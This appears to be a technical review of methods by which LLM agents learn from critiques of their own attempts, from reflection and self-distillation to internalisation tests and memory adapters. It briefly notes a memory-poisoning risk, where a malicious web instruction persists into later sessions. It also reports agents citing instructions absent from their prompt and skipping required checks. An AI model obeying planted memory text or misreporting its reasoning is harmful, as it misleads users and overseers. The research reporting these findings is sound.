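Training and the playbook score nearly the same on a single attempt. Training scores higher in five of the eight rows, with an average lead of about half a point. On Pass@128, it scores higher in all eight, by an average of 5 points. With the playbook, Pass@128 was lower than GRPO's in half the rows, possibly because giving every attempt the same advice makes the attempts more alike.

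Pass@1 matters most for an airline agent because it gets one chance with each customer's booking, and the choice between the two methods hardly affects that score. Pass@128 is more relevant when an agent can test many attempts and keep one that works. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Counterfactual Distillation raised a 72-billion-parameter model's Pass@128 from 37.0% to 47.9% but lowered its Pass@1 from 20.5% to 17.1%.

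Occasional successes also help reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce successes that occur. When the researchers alternated their method with further GRPO training, the Qwen model's Pass@1 on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, reached 78.7%, compared with 70.7% after longer GRPO training alone. On WebShop, the figures were 74.3% and 71.2%. The combined runs also trained the agent to write reflections like those whose branches had succeeded.

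The contribution of the corrected actions is less clear. On ScienceWorld's 150 test tasks, adding them to rehearsal raised Pass@128 by three to seven tasks, depending on the model, and hardly changed Pass@1. This comparison may understate the value of reflection, because some of the successes used for rehearsal came from branches that a reflection had started. Removing the lesson from the training prompt clearly helped, raising Pass@1 on Sokoban from 60.2% to 65.3%.

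### Rewarding the reflection as well

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, published in February, add a check on the correction. Their agent attempts a task $x$, reads the feedback and writes a reflection. It then starts the task again from the beginning with the reflection in its prompt, producing a second attempt $y_2$ with reward $r_2$. The agent learns to reproduce the second attempt without the reflection, but only if that attempt earned a reward:

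$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(r_2 > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(r_2>0)$ is 1 if the reward is positive and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning loss also trains both attempts and the reflection. It is $-\mathbb{E}[A\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\cdot)]$, where $A$ is positive for outputs that earned more than expected. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward, so the agent learns to write reflections that help the second attempt, whether or not they are accurate. In the Reflexion example with the desk lamp, the agent would earn the full reward for a reflection that gave the lamp's location but misdiagnosed the failure.

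Reflections that lead to a high reward also go into a memory that the agent reads when it writes later reflections. Shi and colleagues compared the whole method with reinforcement learning alone, giving both similar amounts of computation per task. They withheld the rules of Sokoban and of FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. HotpotQA requires the agent to search for several facts and combine them.

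| Final reward | Reinforcement learning alone | Full method | Without written reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban, Olmo 3 7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The version without reflection still made a second attempt, with the full record of the first in its prompt and a general instruction to do better. For Qwen on Sokoban, this version accounted for 0.53 of the 0.81 improvement, and the written reflection accounted for the rest. On FrozenLake, the same model did worse with this version than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but adding the reflection made it do better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

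Memory helped less consistently. Removing it lowered Qwen's FrozenLake score to 0.86 but raised Olmo's Sokoban score to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model with poor judgement may store inaccurate reflections early in training and keep reusing them. Neither experiment removed only the distillation loss, so they do not show how much imitation added to the reinforcement learning.

### Matching the agent that has read the critique

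Imitation teaches the agent one action for each history. But an agent that has read a critique also assigns probabilities to every other token it could have written, and self-distillation uses all of them. One model plays two roles. The student reads only the history $h$, and the teacher reads the history followed by the critique $\kappa$. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a method of this kind called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). The student writes a response $y$, and training reduces the distance $D$ between the two roles' predictions at each token:

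$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\sum_k D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h, y_{<k})\;\Big\|\;\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h\oplus\kappa,\, y_{<k})\Big)\right]$$

The bar on $\bar\pi$ means the training step changes only the student. The teacher computes its own probabilities for each token in the student's response, rather than writing a better response. *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses SDPO as a baseline, keeps a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher. It notes that the original method needs neither a reward model nor another attempt.

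The amount of credit for each token that the student wrote is

$$A_k = \log \bar\pi(y_k\mid h\oplus\kappa, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid h, y_{<k})$$

Suppose one token determines whether the airline agent cancels or looks up the booking. The student gives cancelling a probability of 0.7, and the teacher, whose prompt includes the critique that the fare is protected, gives it 0.05. If the student cancels, that token's credit is $\log(0.05/0.7)$, about −2.6. The polite words around it are about equally likely with and without the critique, so their credit is near zero. SDPO needs no rejected action in its data, but it still lowers the probability of the agent's own action wherever the critique makes that action less likely. A wrong critique would lower the probability of a good action in the same way.

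### What the teacher needs to read

SDPO's teacher can learn from feedback on the failed attempt and from a successful attempt at the same task in the same batch. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed ACE) removed the successful examples by allowing only one attempt per task in each batch. SDPO then did much worse on FiNER, which involves labelling financial terms in company filings. An error message can show that a program failed without showing which decision caused the failure.

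Their method, RESD, has the model write a reflection on each failure and adds it to the teacher's prompt. The prompt also contains past solutions and a playbook of lessons modelled on ACE's. ACE's playbook guides the agent during use, but RESD's is given only to the teacher. The table shows the average share of problems solved. In training, every model made one attempt per problem before each update, with up to four consecutive updates on the same problems.

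| Task | Untrained (%) | SDPO (%) | SDPO, also learning from its own successes (%) | RESD (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manufactoria | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 35.8 |
| BouncingSim, easy | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| BouncingSim, medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| FiNER | 39.3 | 40.9 | 50.3 | 53.7 |

In Manufactoria, the model writes a program in a small unfamiliar language to check a tape of coloured symbols. One task was to accept any tape containing the sequence BRBR. The first program referred to a state that did not exist, so it failed every test. The second rejected tapes that began with another colour, and the second reflection advised skipping such symbols. This advice was incomplete, which became clear when the program that followed it looped endlessly on empty tapes. The third reflection limited the rule to tapes with symbols left, and the next program passed every test.

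Removing the reflection had the largest effect on Manufactoria, where the share of individual tests passed fell from 77.0% to 51.4%, still above SDPO's 37.7%. On the easier BouncingSim task, which involves coding simulations of colliding objects, performance declined late in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until the model succeeds fairly often, then switching to GRPO.

A later test supports that restriction. In *ReTeach*, Tang, Li and Yu (2026) ran RESD on mathematics, science and tool-use tasks where an 8-billion-parameter model already scored between 45% and 77%. RESD averaged 62.7%, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model and 64.1% for GRPO, but it scored below the untrained model on all three mathematics tests. Their own method, ReTeach, averaged 65.5%. Its teacher reflects and retries until a verifier accepts an answer or the attempts run out, and training can give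 less weight to problems the teacher never solves. A successful retry is some evidence that the reflection was useful, and RESD does not require one.

The form of the critique can matter too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. One version of the teacher was given a correct reference solution, and another was given a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there. The student's accuracy, averaged over 12 answers to each of 30 test problems, was 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique. Training with GRPO instead gave 19.7%. The size of the critique's gain over the reference solution is uncertain, because the difference is 19 correct answers out of 360 and each figure comes from the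 checkpoint that did best on those same problems.

The credit given to individual tokens may explain this. A reference solution usually uses a different method or notation from the student's, so a teacher given the reference solution assigned low probabilities even to the student's correct steps. When the teacher was given the critique instead, the negative credit was concentrated around the mistake. If the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the quotation and gave that step positive credit. If the same happens with agents, a critique that repeats the faulty cancellation call in full could train the airline agent to cancel more often.

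The critic was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that was given the reference solution, so these results don't show that a small model can write such critiques for itself.

### Training on the critique itself

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, leave the actions out of the training targets altogether. Their agent attempts to fix a fault in a software project and reads the available feedback. The same model then writes four short accounts, or retrospections, of what happened. Each should identify an important decision, weigh the evidence for it, correct it if necessary and say when the lesson applies. Training raises the probability of these accounts:

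$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(c,\,y)}\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid c,\, y_{<k})$$

Here $y$ is a retrospection, $c$ is the prompt containing the record of the attempt, and $T$ is the total number of retrospection tokens. The agent then makes new attempts with the updated weights and without any stored text. In one failed attempt, it had fixed a naming conflict in one function but missed the same conflict in another. In its retrospection, the agent advised checking related functions. It learned to write that advice after reading the attempt, but its training never included the better repair.

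Retrospection training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO took 40 updates and 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%, while retrospection training reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model scored 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper gives two different scores for retrospection training, 26.8% and 29.0%.

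Light and colleagues also adapted several other methods to the same model:

| Training target | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 44.2 |
| Successful second attempts and the reflections behind them (Experiential Reinforcement Learning) | 45.6 |
| Critiques from a stronger model | 46.0 |
| Self-critiques together with successful revisions | 46.8 |
| The model's own attempts, good and bad, with no critique | 47.0 |
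| The model's own retrospections | 49.2 |

The model gained 2.8 points from training on its own unfiltered attempts, over half of the 5 points it gained from training on retrospections. Some of the improvement may therefore come from further training on the model's own text, regardless of what the text contains. The differences are also small, since training on retrospections led training on unfiltered attempts by 2.2 points, or 11 tasks, and led GRPO by six tasks.

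Other results suggest that the content of the retrospections matters. When the researchers asked for retrospections about how to solve the task more directly, the agent's later attempts took 13% fewer turns. They also had GPT-6 Astra label the steps in a fixed set of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. Training on explanations can affect actions because both depend on the same weights, but any account of how it favours correct actions is still a hypothesis.

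The method reached the same 49.2% when the retrospections were written without the final test result, perhaps because the agent had run its own tests during the attempt. However, the researchers had used test results to choose the training tasks, keeping only those that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

Light and colleagues also report learning on tasks that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. After separate training on each task, the success rate was 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. This is weak evidence of learning, because a model that already succeeded at those rates would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, respectively. The result on a third task is more convincing, because the success rate rose from two in 64 attempts (about 3%) to 12%.

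The method does not filter out mistaken retrospections. If the airline agent wrongly concluded that it should refuse all cancellations, training would make that conclusion more likely the next time it reviewed a similar attempt. It would also refuse more customers if what it learns from explanations carries over to its actions, as it must for the method to be useful.

### What a rejected action adds

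Imitating the correct action also makes mistakes somewhat less likely. Suppose the airline agent looks up the booking with probability 0.2, cancels with 0.7 and promises a refund with 0.1. If each action has its own score, an imitation step on the lookup changes the three scores in proportion to +0.8, −0.7 and −0.1, so the most likely mistake falls most. A DPO step that prefers the lookup to the cancellation changes them in proportion to +1, −1 and 0. As the cancellation becomes rarer, imitation pushes it down less, whereas DPO continues to target it until the margin between the two actions is large. A rejected action is therefore most useful when the agent has a specific habit to break.

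DPO gets no information about the refund promise because neither action in the pair contains it, so nothing in the loss stops likelihood displacement from shifting probability to that promise. Imitation, unlike DPO, cannot reduce its loss while making the corrected action less likely.

*DeLoop* (2026) tests how useful rejected actions are for training an agent to stop repeating itself. The 8-billion-parameter agent worked from a summarised history and often got stuck in loops. The researchers collected 8,000 pairs of actions in which the rejected action continued a loop and the chosen one broke it, then trained the agent on the same pairs in different ways.

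| Training | Loop rate (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Imitation of the chosen action | 37.7 | 21.3 |
| KTO | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.9 |

The rejected actions had a large effect on the agent's loops but little effect on its success. Imitation did more harm than good, and even DPO raised the success rate by only 0.8 points. The preference pairs came from detecting repeated actions, so the experiment doesn't test the quality of critiques.

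*ADAPT* (2025) has the closest comparison of training with and without rejected actions on the same reflections. Its task requires an assistant to discover a user's preferences while carrying out a task for them. DPO, which uses both chosen and rejected actions, satisfied 44.1% of preferences for users like those in training and 42.9% for new ones. Imitating only the chosen actions satisfied 35.3% and 34.9%. Reflection made a larger difference, since DPO on a teacher's actions without reflection satisfied only 17.5% and 16.5%. DPO's 8-to-9-point advantage over imitation may not come from the rejected actions. The paper attributes it to DPO keeping the model close to a reference model, which limited overfitting on a small dataset. Testing imitation with a similar constraint would separate the two explanations.

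A compromise is to add a likelihood term for the chosen action. Chen and Yuille's preference training needed this term to beat imitation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. It predicts that DPO will behave much like imitation when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are drawn from the current model. Those experiments used single replies, and a random sample from the model may not contain a mistake as specific as a loop.

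*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) builds pairs in almost this way. The teacher, which has extra information in its prompt, writes the chosen response, and the student's response becomes the rejected one. This doesn't require a critic to label mistakes, but it can reject a correct response. Counterfactual Distillation could supply more precise pairs, because each corrected action replaces one that the agent took given the same history. Training on the corrected actions alone, and then on the pairs, would test what the rejected actions add when the agent writes its own critique.

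## What it means for a lesson to be internalised

A lesson is internalised if it still governs the agent's behaviour when the text that taught it is absent from the prompt. The basic test is therefore to remove the text and see whether the behaviour remains. In an earlier example, advice in the prompt raised the airline agent's probability of looking up a booking before cancelling it from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose that advice came from a critique, and that a developer trains the agent on it, deletes it from the prompt and measures a probability of 0.75. Training has then preserved

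$$\frac{0.75-0.3}{0.9-0.3}=75\%$$

of the effect that the critique had in the prompt.

### Passing the test for the wrong reason

An agent can improve without learning the content of the text used to train it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by self-distillation, with extra text in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy on three contests rose by 10.6 points when this text was the correct solution to each problem, and by 17.5 points when it was only an instruction to be brief. Wrong solutions and solutions to other problems also produced large gains.

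The instruction to be brief made the teacher's predictions more certain, so the student may only have learned to commit to an answer. An instruction to question every step had little or no effect on certainty and added only 1.7 points. A developer therefore needs a control, such as the same training with a critique of an unrelated task. If the airline agent looks up bookings just as often after this control training, the content of the original critique did not cause the improvement.

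An agent can also keep the behaviour but cite guidance that is no longer in its prompt. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, had models attempt tasks with written guidance, called a skill, in the prompt. They then removed the skill and trained the same models to imitate their successful attempts. After training, 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts referred to the missing skill. The airline agent would be making the same mistake if it wrote "the guide says to look up the booking" when it had no guide.

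Telling the model not to mention the skill made the problem worse. The share of training attempts that mentioned it rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, and some now referred to the instruction itself. It worked better to use a small classifier to find sentences that mention the skill and skip them in training. The classifier uses each sentence's meaning as well as how much the skill raises its probability, because the skill also makes good plans more likely. This cut the mentions by between 72.5% and 94.6% without reducing task success.

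Liu and colleagues' models scored 3.8 to 8.0 points higher on task completion when the skill was left out of the training prompt. *AutoMaster* (2026) reports the opposite. When tested without the skill, its models did better if the training prompt had included it, with identical attempts as training data. Removing the skill text before training is therefore not always better.

Another test of whether a lesson has been internalised is to put its text back in the prompt after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that this lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of models and tasks. One 3-billion-parameter model answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly before training, or 73.2% with a prompt written for the task. After training, it reached 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. Training had constrained the model's behaviour only when the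 prompt was absent, so its behaviour with the prompt could drift.

Wang and colleagues regard this as a failure of internalisation, but it may instead be a failure to process the familiar prompt properly after the weights have changed. Either way, a developer who trains on a critique and also leaves it in the playbook may make the agent worse. The remedy Wang and colleagues propose penalises differences between the model's outputs with and without the text. In 12 of the 14 cases, this reduced how often the text overturned correct answers. But it can teach a model to ignore useful text. In one game where the text still helped after training, the remedy lowered the win rate with the text from 86.5% to 70.1%.

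*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal test to decide when to withdraw skills during reinforcement learning. It regularly compares the agent's success with and without each skill's text and drops any skill that no longer helps. It also limits how many skills can be kept, and lowers that limit to zero by the end of training. If success is the same with and without the text, the agent may have learned the skill, or the skill may never have been useful. The result is evidence of learning only if the text helped earlier.

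### A rule or a memorised reply

Suppose all the training examples concern protected tickets, and one agent learns the rule "look up a booking before changing it" while another memorises the reply "I'm sorry, I can't cancel this fare". Without the critique, both leave the database correct on similar tasks, so telling them apart requires stricter tests.

| Test | Request | Learned rule | Memorised reply |
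|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded task | "I can't fly on Friday, please get rid of it" | Looks up the booking | May not recognise the request |
| Same lesson, new task | Move a flight to another date | Looks up the booking, then applies the rules | Changes the date at once |
| Same task, different facts | Cancel a refundable ticket | Looks up the booking and cancels it | Refuses |
| Lesson does not apply | Ask about the baggage allowance | Answers the question | May refuse |

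The refundable ticket is the most informative case because the two agents leave the database in different states. The last test can also show whether training has damaged other abilities. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, it became substantially less accurate at recognising harmful content.

These tests measure the agent at a single moment. To test retention, the developer would train the agent on something else, such as seat upgrades, and then run all the tests again.

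### Whether a stored note is only a memo

Xu and colleagues argue that memory stored as text is like a memo, and that internalised learning requires a lasting change in the model or an attached learned component. Their first premise is that storing a critique does not change the model, so the model has internalised nothing.

That is true under the removal test, but applying a note to a new case also takes reasoning. Xu et al. cite work by Akyürek et al. and Dai et al. suggesting that a simplified language model can carry out a form of gradient descent, the usual method of training, just by reading examples. Xu et al. reply that the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Whether to call it learning is partly a choice of words, but in practice what matters is what the agent can do without the text.

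Their next premise is that an agent with only text memory remains a novice, since its ability without the notes never grows. This matters little for a short rule that the developer can put in every prompt, but more for a large collection in which the agent has to find the right note. Only 3.2% of the attempts collected for *SkillCore* (2026) successfully loaded a skill and then acted. Some of the other attempts may not have needed a skill, so this figure does not measure how often an agent missed useful advice. Training does not guarantee that a lesson will be available either, because later training can overwrite it.

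The strongest premise concerns new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose an airline has 20 conditions, such as fare type or a delayed flight, and each decision depends on two of them. There are $N=190$ pairs. An agent with $n$ solved pairs in memory gets those right, and on the rest the unchanged model succeeds at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

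$$\frac{n}{N}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

If $\bar\alpha=0.6$, the agent needs at least 143 stored cases to reach 90%. For a fixed $\bar\alpha$, this number grows roughly with the square of the number of conditions. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of examples a suitable learner needs depends instead on the complexity of the underlying rule, so a simple rule can require far fewer.

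But a critique can state the rule itself, and a model that reads the critique may apply the rule correctly to pairs it has never seen. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if $\bar\alpha$ reaches 0.9, the theorem no longer gives training an advantage. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the right rule, and fine-tuning a language model may not find it.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compares giving a model invented facts in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same facts. Some test questions only reworded a fact, while others reversed it, combined two facts, or asked about a category when the model had been told only what its parent category was. In one test, the model learned facts that gave a fictional celebrity's name before the description, then had to identify the name from the description.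 Accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning and nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt.

The prompt generally did better on the other tests too, though it gave little advantage on the held-out categories. Most of these tests concern facts, whereas an agent's lesson is usually a procedure. A preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure showed broadly the same pattern.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning then often worked better than giving the model the facts in its prompt. Training on self-critique can work similarly if the agent first uses the critique to work out better actions in many situations. Examples with protected tickets, refundable tickets and date changes would teach the agent more of the rule than one corrected cancellation.

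However, Xu and colleagues cite *ParamMem* (2026), in which training reflections into the weights worked better than storing them as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. They conclude that the better method depends on the task.

Their final premise is that saving notes automatically creates a security risk, because a malicious instruction from one web page can affect later sessions. If each interaction has a 0.1% chance of leaving such a note and nobody removes any, the chance of at least one after 1,000 interactions is 63%. However, the same malicious text could enter the training data, and its effect on the weights may be harder to find and remove than a note.

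The argument shows that an agent needs a lasting change to retain a new behaviour without the note, but not that it needs one to generalise. Xu and colleagues recommend using both text memory and controlled training. They have proposed, but not run, an experiment in which agents meet concepts separately over many sessions, then face new combinations of them. It would compare stored cases, stored rules, training and a hybrid, with equal resources for each, and test agents with and without the notes.

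### What an adapter remembers

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how long trained memories last. Each of eight users in a conversation benchmark had a separate LoRA adapter, which was updated after every session by self-distillation. The teacher could read recent memories, while the student answered without them.

The adapter answered 59.9% of questions correctly when they first became answerable, compared with 47.8% for a system that retrieved stored text. Retrieval overtook the adapter after roughly 20 sessions, and after 80 sessions the adapter's accuracy had fallen to 32.4% and the retrieval system's to 40.1%. The training method also mattered, since ordinary imitation on the same data reached only 36.9% at the start.

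When asked about a fact that had never been recorded, such as a salary or body weight the user had not mentioned, the adapter also sometimes invented an answer, which could change from one occasion to the next. A retrieval system, by contrast, can detect when its search returns nothing relevant. Without examples of refusing to answer, the adapter's accuracy on such questions fell from 88% to 1%.

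This habit of refusing lasted much better than the facts. After 100 sessions, accuracy on unrecorded facts was still 88.1%, while accuracy on every other type of question had collapsed. A general habit such as looking up a booking might also outlast a detail such as a 24-hour limit. But training included new refusal examples throughout, so the experiment does not show that a habit lasts without practice.

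Rehearsing old answers reduced forgetting but also retaught outdated facts, such as a user's old address. Fang and colleagues got their best result, 66.1%, by checking the adapter's answers against stored text and writing a new answer when the text did not support the first.

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes TMEM, an agent that updates a small adapter during a task. When its history grows too long, TMEM turns the history into questions and answers, trains the adapter on them, and clears the history from its prompt. The adapter has no effect at the start of each episode, so it serves as memory for one long task and does not carry a lesson to the next.

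On a test of long conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model using TMEM scored 41.2 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 36.5 using a running summary and 29.2 using retrieval. On a second conversation test, TMEM and retrieval both scored about 25.7. When TMEM trained on the raw conversation instead of questions and answers, its score on the first test fell to 10.4. Fang and colleagues also found raw text to be poor training material. This favours training an agent on the corrected action rather than the record of the failed attempt.

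### What it costs to keep reading a note

A 2,000-token note read at each of 10,000 steps adds 20 million input tokens, without counting any savings from caching, which reuses earlier work on an unchanged part of the prompt. Suppose the alternative is one training run on 500 examples of 4,000 tokens, each used three times, for a total of 6 million tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so the run requires about as much computation as reading 18 million tokens.

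In this example, training becomes cheaper than rereading the note after 9,000 steps. If caching cuts the cost of rereading to a tenth, break-even moves to 90,000 steps. This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting and checking the examples, testing the trained agent, and retraining it when the lesson changes.

The number of input tokens an adapter saves depends on how much text it replaces. Fang and colleagues' adapter saved about 240,000 input tokens per question compared with putting the whole extracted memory in the prompt, so it took about 600 questions to offset the extra tokens used to prepare the training data. Compared with retrieval, it saved only about 310 tokens per question, so offsetting them would take more than 100,000 questions. These estimates exclude the computation used for the distillation itself.

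Other changes can make the token savings from internalising skills look larger than they are. On household tasks, Lu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent read 380 tokens per step, compared with 2,210 for an agent with skills in its prompt. But they also compressed their agent's history into images. An agent with an ordinary text history and no skills read 1,020 tokens per step, so removing the skills accounts for about 1,190 of the 1,830 tokens saved.

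Training during use takes more memory. On the first conversation test, TMEM used 22.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, while retrieval and summaries each used about 13. It took 6.6 seconds per episode, which was slower than summaries at 5.1 but faster than retrieval at 15.3.

### Inspecting, changing and moving a lesson

A developer can read a stored note, but the note may no longer contain the whole lesson. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that repeated summarising removes rare details. For example, an instruction never to call the production database directly might survive the first summary but be missing by the third. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, add that errors can spread through a memory that grows without limits.

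The developer of a trained agent has to infer the lesson from its behaviour, using tests like those in the booking example. The agent's own explanation is unreliable if it cites instructions that are not in its prompt.

Lessons stored as text are also easier to edit. If the airline extends its cancellation period from 24 hours to 48, the developer only has to change one number in a note. An agent that has learned to look up the booking and consult the current rulebook needs no change, but one that has learned the 24-hour limit needs new training. Adding the new limit to its prompt may not be enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that recalls rules missing from its prompt could keep following them even when the prompt contradicts them, although they did not test this.

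A developer can delete a note by removing it and any copies or summaries. Detaching an adapter removes everything it contains, so deleting a single lesson may require retraining from an earlier version without the relevant examples. Xu and colleagues recommend separate adapters for separate purposes, saved versions, and records of each training example's source. With one adapter per user, as in Fang and colleagues' system, a developer can remove one user's trained memory without affecting anyone else's.

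A note can be given to a new model, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained for. But the new model may not benefit from the note. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a smaller model did worse with a larger model's lessons in its prompt, although it could learn from them through distillation. A developer who trains a lesson into an adapter should therefore keep the critique and the original attempts for training the next model.

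## Prompts and weights compared on the same tasks

A comparison between prompts and weights is fair only if both methods start from the same model, tasks and experience. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues made such a comparison by giving Qwen3.5-9B the same series of tasks and letting it learn from its past attempts by reading them, training on them, or both. Reading helped much more than training, and doing both helped slightly more than reading alone. Other studies have found different results, including one in which training did much better.

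### Learning from a series of related tasks

The 109 tasks come from four environments. The agent fixes bugs in the Python library xarray (22 tasks), manages files through AppWorld's simulated apps (21), measures temperatures and melting points in ScienceWorld (22), and corrects faulty queries to a financial database (44). Tasks in the same environment share details that an agent can reuse, such as the layout of the code or the command that moves a file.

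The agent attempts each new task 16 times, and its score is the success rate of those attempts. It learns from them only after this scoring. It makes one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task, which add experience but do not count towards the score. Any improvement in the scores must therefore come from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the series of tasks in five random orders.

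To adapt the agent through context, the program copies whole past attempts and their results into the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tried four versions, two that kept only successes and two that also kept failures. When the prompt reached the limit, one version of each kind dropped the oldest attempts and the other stopped adding new ones.

To adapt the agent through its weights, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter with either SDPO, the self-distillation method, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO credits each attempt with its reward minus the average reward for its group of attempts at the same task.

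The table gives success rates in per cent. The context rows show the version with the highest mean, which kept only successes and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| What changed | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
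| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Including past attempts in the prompt raised the mean success rate to between 43.5% and 49.4% across the four versions. Even the weakest version gained 14.7 points, compared with 8.2 for GRPO. A few examples were often enough. Attempts at xarray tasks are so long that one version could fit attempts at only about three tasks in the prompt, yet the agent's success rate on xarray tasks rose from 13.4% to 35.6%.

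The benefit of adding GRPO to the best context version is less certain, since the gain averaged 2.2 points but ranged from −0.6 to 6.7 across the five task orders. The evidence is stronger for the version that kept failed attempts and stopped adding new ones when the context was full. GRPO raised that version's mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in every environment and every order. So GRPO helped most where the context was least useful on its own, perhaps because training taught the agent which parts of a fixed and flawed set of examples to follow.

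The comparison between GRPO and SDPO does not isolate the effect of the loss, because GRPO made eight weight updates from 32 attempts on each task, while SDPO made three from 48.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With past attempts in its prompt, the agent explored less. It searched the xarray code less often, almost stopped consulting AppWorld's documentation, and looked around the ScienceWorld rooms less. But it also skipped steps that the current task required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first.

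Adding GRPO kept most of the savings and brought back many of the checks. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. With only past attempts to guide it, the agent in one run asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without rereading the requests. After GRPO training was added, it calculated the correct $29.75 and reread the requests before submitting. All 16 attempts at this task succeeded with GRPO, up from 10, and the share in which the agent inspected the final state rose from 6% to 44%.

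Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that past attempts encourage shortcuts, and that GRPO corrects this because attempts that skip a necessary check receive less reward. This is plausible, but they did not test it by forcing or forbidding checks, and more checking did not always accompany more success. On one database task, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded twice, while the agent with context and SDPO never ran one and succeeded six times.

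They also ran a form of the removal test on agents that had learned by both routes, taking away either the stored attempts or the trained adapter and repeating the same tasks. On xarray, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored attempts alone. The adapter alone also beat the original model in ScienceWorld and on the database, so some of what the agent had learned was in the weights. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, and the stored attempts supplied most of the benefit. Because the agents had already practised these tasks, the adapters may have memorised particular solutions.

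### Rewriting the prompt with fewer attempts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with a method closer to self-critique. In this method, a language model reads a few attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt's instructions. The program keeps the new prompt only if it outscores the old one on the same small batch of tasks, and then scores it on a larger validation set.

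GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation task, favouring those that do so on many. A prompt that handles an unusual case well can therefore contribute to later versions even if its average score is poor.

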